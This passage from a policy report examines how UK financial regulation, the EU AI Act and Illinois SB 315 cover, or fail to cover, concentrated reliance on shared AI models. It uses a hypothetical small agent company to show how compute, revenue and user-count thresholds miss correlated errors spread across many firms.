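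Many British financial firms already depend on outside models. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 196 financial firms in 2026. The three largest suppliers of access to base models accounted for 54% of the relationships that firms reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The three largest cloud and computing suppliers accounted for 79% of relationships in that category. Firms described many of their cloud suppliers as critical and difficult to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving one.

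Firms also know much less about the AI they buy than the AI they build. In *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, Wraight (2026) reports that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their own systems, but only 24% claimed it of systems from outside suppliers. Most relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. These results describe the firms that responded rather than the whole sector, and many of the detailed answers come from only 105 of them. The danger from agents is probably modest for now, since only 2% of respondents had given them broad autonomy.

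DORA and the British regime deal mainly with outages and cyberattacks. If a designated cloud provider fails, supervisors can ask why it had no backup. But a base model could misjudge the same kind of borrower at 50 banks without any interruption in service, and a backup model might not help, since it could misjudge the same borrowers.

The FCA expects firms to stress-test their AI systems, keep a fallback and understand their reliance on any single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*. A Bank of England article on harnesses for cyber defence, described in Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience*, sets no new rules but suggests that building harnesses from interchangeable parts may make it easier to switch models. A useful next step would be to measure whether two models make the same errors, which a bank could do by testing both on its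 past cases.

These regimes can partly ease the tension between supervision and independence. Supervisors can concentrate on layers that already have few suppliers, such as cloud computing and base models, while requiring the many firms that use those suppliers to keep an alternative. However, customers may see designation as a mark of safety and crowd towards the designated suppliers. British regulators stress that designation is not an authorisation, and firms remain responsible for their choice of supplier.

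### How AI laws count

Under general AI laws, who is regulated depends mostly on measurements of a single model or company. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Act uses this term for risks from the most capable models, whether or not failures spread from one user to another. The European Commission can also designate a model below the computing threshold as posing systemic risk, after considering the criteria in Annex XIII.

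Two of the criteria concern reach. They are the number of registered end users, for which the annex gives no threshold, and the model's impact on the EU market. The Commission must presume that this impact is high if the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Reaching that number does not by itself place the model in the systemic-risk category, because the Commission must still decide whether the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

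A count of this kind applies to each model separately. Ten similar models with 9,000 business users each would reach 90,000 businesses without any passing the threshold, even if all ten made the same mistakes. Users of open-weight models are also hard to count, because people can copy the models without registering and the developers may have no list of users.

Illinois uses revenue rather than user numbers to decide which developers have heavier duties. Its law, SB 315, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and the heavier duties apply to those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that California and New York use the same revenue threshold, but only Illinois requires an annual independent audit.

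Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford an auditor, but it doesn't reliably show how many copies of a model exist. A developer that gives its weights away may reach millions of people and earn very little from them. Rules based on reach can therefore treat the same developer quite differently from rules based on revenue. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and 20,000 European business users meets the EU's presumption about reach but falls far below the Illinois revenue threshold.

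Both laws also rely on training compute, which becomes a worse guide to ability as training gets more efficient. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, GPT-5 used more than six times the EU threshold but only two-thirds of the Illinois threshold. By the same estimates, Kimi K2.5 falls below both thresholds, though it scored close to GPT-5 on public benchmarks. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a capability that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today will drop below the Illinois threshold in eight months and below the EU threshold in under three years.

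Toner's distinction applies here too, because a compute threshold follows the frontier fairly well but can't contain a fixed level of capability. The number of models above the threshold will also grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful in 2026. Legislators could raise the threshold to keep the number manageable, but that would exclude more models as capable as today's best.

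Many of the duties have not started. In the EU, the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, until December 2027 or August 2028. California's law is in force, and New York's begins in January 2027. SB 315 had not taken effect by the end of 2026, and it does not require large developers to publish a safety framework until January 1, 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

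### A small company with a widely used agent

Suppose a company with 20 employees sells an agent that writes competitor reports, and the bicycle-light firm is one of its customers. The company has 12,000 business customers in the EU, each paying $50 a month, which gives it $7.2 million a year. It also has some customers in Illinois. The agent runs on GPT-6 Astra, which the company rents from OpenAI and has not modified. OpenAI hasn't published the model's training compute, so assume it exceeds both thresholds.

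| Party | Main duties under the EU AI Act | Duties under Illinois SB 315 once they apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Test the model, reduce its systemic risks, secure it, report serious incidents and give technical information to companies that build on it | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, report incidents and pay for a yearly audit |
| The agent company | Make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | None |
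| The bicycle-light firm | Almost none for this task | None |

The agent company has more than 10,000 business users, but the figure in Annex XIII applies to general-purpose models, and the company sells a product built on one. It is also unclear whether its customers count as users of GPT-6 Astra, since they registered with the agent company and OpenAI may see only a single business customer. How they are counted makes no difference for OpenAI, which the compute threshold already covers, but it could determine whether a smaller model comes to the Commission's attention.

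The agent company would have no duties under Illinois's SB 315 even if its revenue grew to $600 million, because the law applies only to companies that train frontier models and this company hasn't trained any models.

Suppose the company replaces GPT-6 Astra with an open-weight model whose training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Under SB 315, nobody in the chain has any duty. In the EU, the model's developer has only the basic duties for general-purpose models, some of which the Act waives for open-source releases. If the agent company fine-tunes the model on a few thousand reports, it doesn't become a model provider. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and a short fine-tuning run would use a tiny fraction of that.

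The customer's purpose can matter more than the number of customers. If the company adapted its agent to rank job applicants, it would be selling a high-risk system under EU law. It would then need a risk management system, technical documentation and automatic logs, among other things. *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists exemptions for narrow or preparatory tasks, but none applies to a system that profiles people. Employers using the agent would also have duties, including human oversight. But the EU rules apply to each hiring system separately, so they could miss cases where every employer's agent rejects the same applicant for the same mistaken reason.

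If the customers were banks, DORA would require them to list their contracts with the agent company in their registers, and regulators could see how many banks use it. For ordinary businesses, neither of the two AI laws requires anyone to find out that 12,000 of them rely on the same agent. OpenAI must assess its model and the agent company must disclose that it uses AI, but neither company has to check what happens when thousands of rivals receive similar reports on the same morning and change their prices in response.

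A rule could fill part of this gap by requiring any company whose agent has more than, say, 10,000 business customers to tell a regulator how many it has, which base model the agent uses and whether the company has tested a substitute. Reporting would take a small company perhaps a few days a year. The rule would miss people who run open-weight agents themselves, but it would show where the largest groups of dependent firms are.

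The table sets out the main instruments, including some that no government has yet made compulsory.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it catches | What escapes once copies exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged or restricted release | The developer, usually by its own choice | Misuse by people the developer has not approved | Rival systems and open-weight equivalents |
| Export controls | Sellers of chips or models | Large training projects in the restricted countries | Models that people have already downloaded, and training that needs few chips |
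| Limits on open weights | Developers in the countries that adopt them | New releases of dangerous models | Earlier releases and releases from other countries |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Companies that provide base models | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or those the Commission designates | Efficient smaller models, and the combined reach of several similar ones |
| EU duties for high-risk uses, from December 2027 | Sellers and users of the systems | Faults in one system used for hiring, lending and similar decisions | Ordinary office work, and errors that many systems share |
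| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Severe risks from the largest developers' models | Companies that build agents on other firms' models, and models below the threshold |
| Agent identifiers and logs | Whoever runs an agent, if services insist on them | Which agents acted and what they have in common | Agents that never need a service that checks |
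| Incident reporting | Frontier developers in Illinois; financial firms in Britain | Severe incidents and, in British finance, significant near-misses | Small faults spread across thousands of firms |
| DORA and the UK critical third parties regime | Designated suppliers to the financial sector | Weak protection against outages and attacks | Suppliers without a designation, and mistakes that cause no outage |
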